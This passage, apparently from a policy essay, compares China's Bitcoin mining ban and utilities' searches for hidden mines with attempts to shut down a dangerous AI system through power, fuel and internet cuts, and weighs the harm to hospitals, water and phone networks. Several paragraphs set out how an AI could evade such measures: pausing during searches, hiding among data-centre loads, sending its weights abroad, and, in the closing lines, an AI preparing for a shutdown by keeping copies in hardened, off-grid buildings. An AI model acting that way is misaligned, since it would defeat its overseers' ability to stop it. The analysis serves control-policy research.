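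Within six months, the Bitcoin network's computing power had recovered almost to its level before the ban. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57.47 exahashes per second on June 27, 2021, and 193.64 on December 21. By February 2022, the network had reached a record of 248.11. Much of the growth was abroad. The American share rose from 16.8% at the end of April 2021 to 35.4% in August, and Kazakhstan's share more than doubled.

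China's recorded share of the network's computing power dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.29% in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. The Cambridge Centre thinks it more likely that many miners had never stopped and had used foreign relay servers to hide their location. By January 2022 the share had slipped to 21.11%, but the whole network had grown, so the computing power recorded in China was about 30% higher than in September, despite the ban.

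The Chinese government kept looking for cryptocurrency miners. A national notice in September 2021 prohibited new mining projects, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The next month, officials found hundreds of miners using electricity at public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). In 2022, Shanghai made data centre operators check their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Any operator that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委 市发展改革委关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022).

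Even so, China was again the world's third-largest Bitcoin-mining country in October 2025, with a 14% share, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025).

Kazakhstan provides a small test of a network shutdown. Power failures in late 2021 and a week without internet in January 2022 forced cryptocurrency miners there to suspend work. The country's mining capacity in January was only 9% below its October peak, even though the government had also raised taxes on miners and begun to close unregistered mines. The shutdown stopped the machines while it lasted but seems to have had little effect afterwards.

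### Searching for miners through the electricity supply

Utilities in several countries look for hidden cryptocurrency mines by comparing the electricity they send out with the electricity they bill for. In western Bulgaria, the distributor ERM Zapad expects to lose 2–3% for technical reasons and treats any substantially larger gap as possible theft. According to Money.bg's *От битови нарушения към криптоферми*, the company made 102,686 inspections in the first ten months of 2025 and recorded 999 violations, about one per hundred inspections. Most involved households, and the figures don't show how many involved mining.

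The mines it did find were large. One in the village of Herakovo drew 1.5 to 2 megawatts and earned more than 1.5 million leva in about two and a half months. That much power could run at least 100 copies of Kimi K3.

In Malaysia, police work with the national utility to find cryptocurrency miners who steal electricity. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that they carried out 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, seized 75,578 machines (about 25 per raid) and arrested 629 people. Some mines are in ordinary houses. The country still loses an estimated 700 million ringgit ($177 million) a year to this theft, according to VietnamPlus' *Bitcoin mining power theft causes great losses for Malaysia*.

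Electricity meters can miss even a large bitcoin mine. In July 2026, Thai investigators found about 1,900 mining machines in two factories that had connected directly to a 22,000-volt line, so the meters recorded almost none of the power they used. MGR Online's *รัฐบาลเปิดปฏิบัติการ "SILENT VOLT" ทลายแก๊งลักไฟขุดบิทคอยน์ เสียหาย 280 ล้าน ยึดเครื่องขุด 1,900 ตัว* adds that the prime minister told customs officials to find out how the machines had entered the country.

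These searches are poorly suited to finding AI mainly because they look for stolen electricity. Electricity is a large part of a miner's costs, so stealing it can determine whether mining is profitable. A server that can run Kimi K3 uses only about $12,000 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a small fraction of the machine's price. Its owner has little reason to steal, and if the owner pays the bill, no electricity is missing from the utility's accounts.

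### How far the comparison holds

The Chinese case is good evidence that a government can shut down known sites within days if it controls the electricity supplier. However, registered miners lost their power first, and AI companies may hesitate to register if they expect the same treatment. An annual payment for having a tested cut-off would give them a reason to register.

Mining moved abroad because other countries allowed it, and a ban on dangerous AI in one country could likewise push it abroad. China could be fairly satisfied with removing most of the mining from its territory, but a government trying to stop a dangerous AI system could not accept a fifth of it still running.

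Large AI training runs should be harder to rebuild than mining operations. Each mining machine works alone, so a miner can move it by truck to wherever power is cheap. A developer that lost a big data centre would struggle to replace its scarce, closely linked chips in six months, and export controls could make this harder. Runs like Covenant-72B are closer to mining in how easily they could be rebuilt.

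A finished AI model is easier to hide than a cryptocurrency mine. Miners lose money whenever their machines are off, so they run them day and night, and a utility can look for that steady load. The owner of an AI system can pause it during a search, run it only when a factory next door is busy, or place it in a data centre where heavy consumption is normal. Miners also gather where electricity is cheap, so the Chinese authorities knew where to look. The price of electricity hardly matters for a single AI server, so it could be anywhere.

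A model is also easier to move than a mining operation. Chinese miners had to ship their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States, but a model's owner can send the weights as a file and rent chips at the destination.

### The harm to everyone else

A regional power cut would affect every home, hospital and business in the area. Hospitals have generators, but many patients who depend on breathing machines or dialysis at home do not. Waterworks need electricity to treat and pump water, and once the tanks are empty, taps run dry, starting on higher ground. Mobile phone masts often have batteries for only a few hours, so people may be unable to call an ambulance.

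Gruetzemacher expects the widest measures to affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. Supply chains depend so heavily on computers that a network failure lasting several days could leave shops without deliveries. Cutting natural gas to stop on-site power plants could be especially dangerous in a cold country in winter. An internet shutdown would cause harm even if the power stayed on. Vermeer lists industrial controls, banking, public safety and traffic control among the services that depend on the internet.

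Stronger backup systems for these services would make a cut less harmful, and Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would then be more willing to order one. The threat of a cut might also deter an AI system that plans ahead, but only if the system expects the cut to work. That is doubtful if it can choose to run on machines that don't need the grid.

A data centre's backup diesel typically lasts much longer than a phone mast's batteries, so for about the first two days a power cut would do more to isolate the people looking for the AI system than to stop it. After that, the authorities would mainly control the system through fuel supplies. They could send diesel to hospitals and refuse it to data centres, but they would need guards at the depots and a list of sites with their own gas or solar power.

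A 13-kilowatt-hour home battery could power a small system, such as the four Mac Studios that ran Kimi K2 Thinking, for more than a day, and rooftop solar panels could recharge it. An electromagnetic pulse might destroy computers in an ordinary house, but those in a metal-clad building with surge protection and generators could survive the pulse and keep running without the grid. An AI system that had prepared for a shutdown would presumably keep its copies in such buildings.
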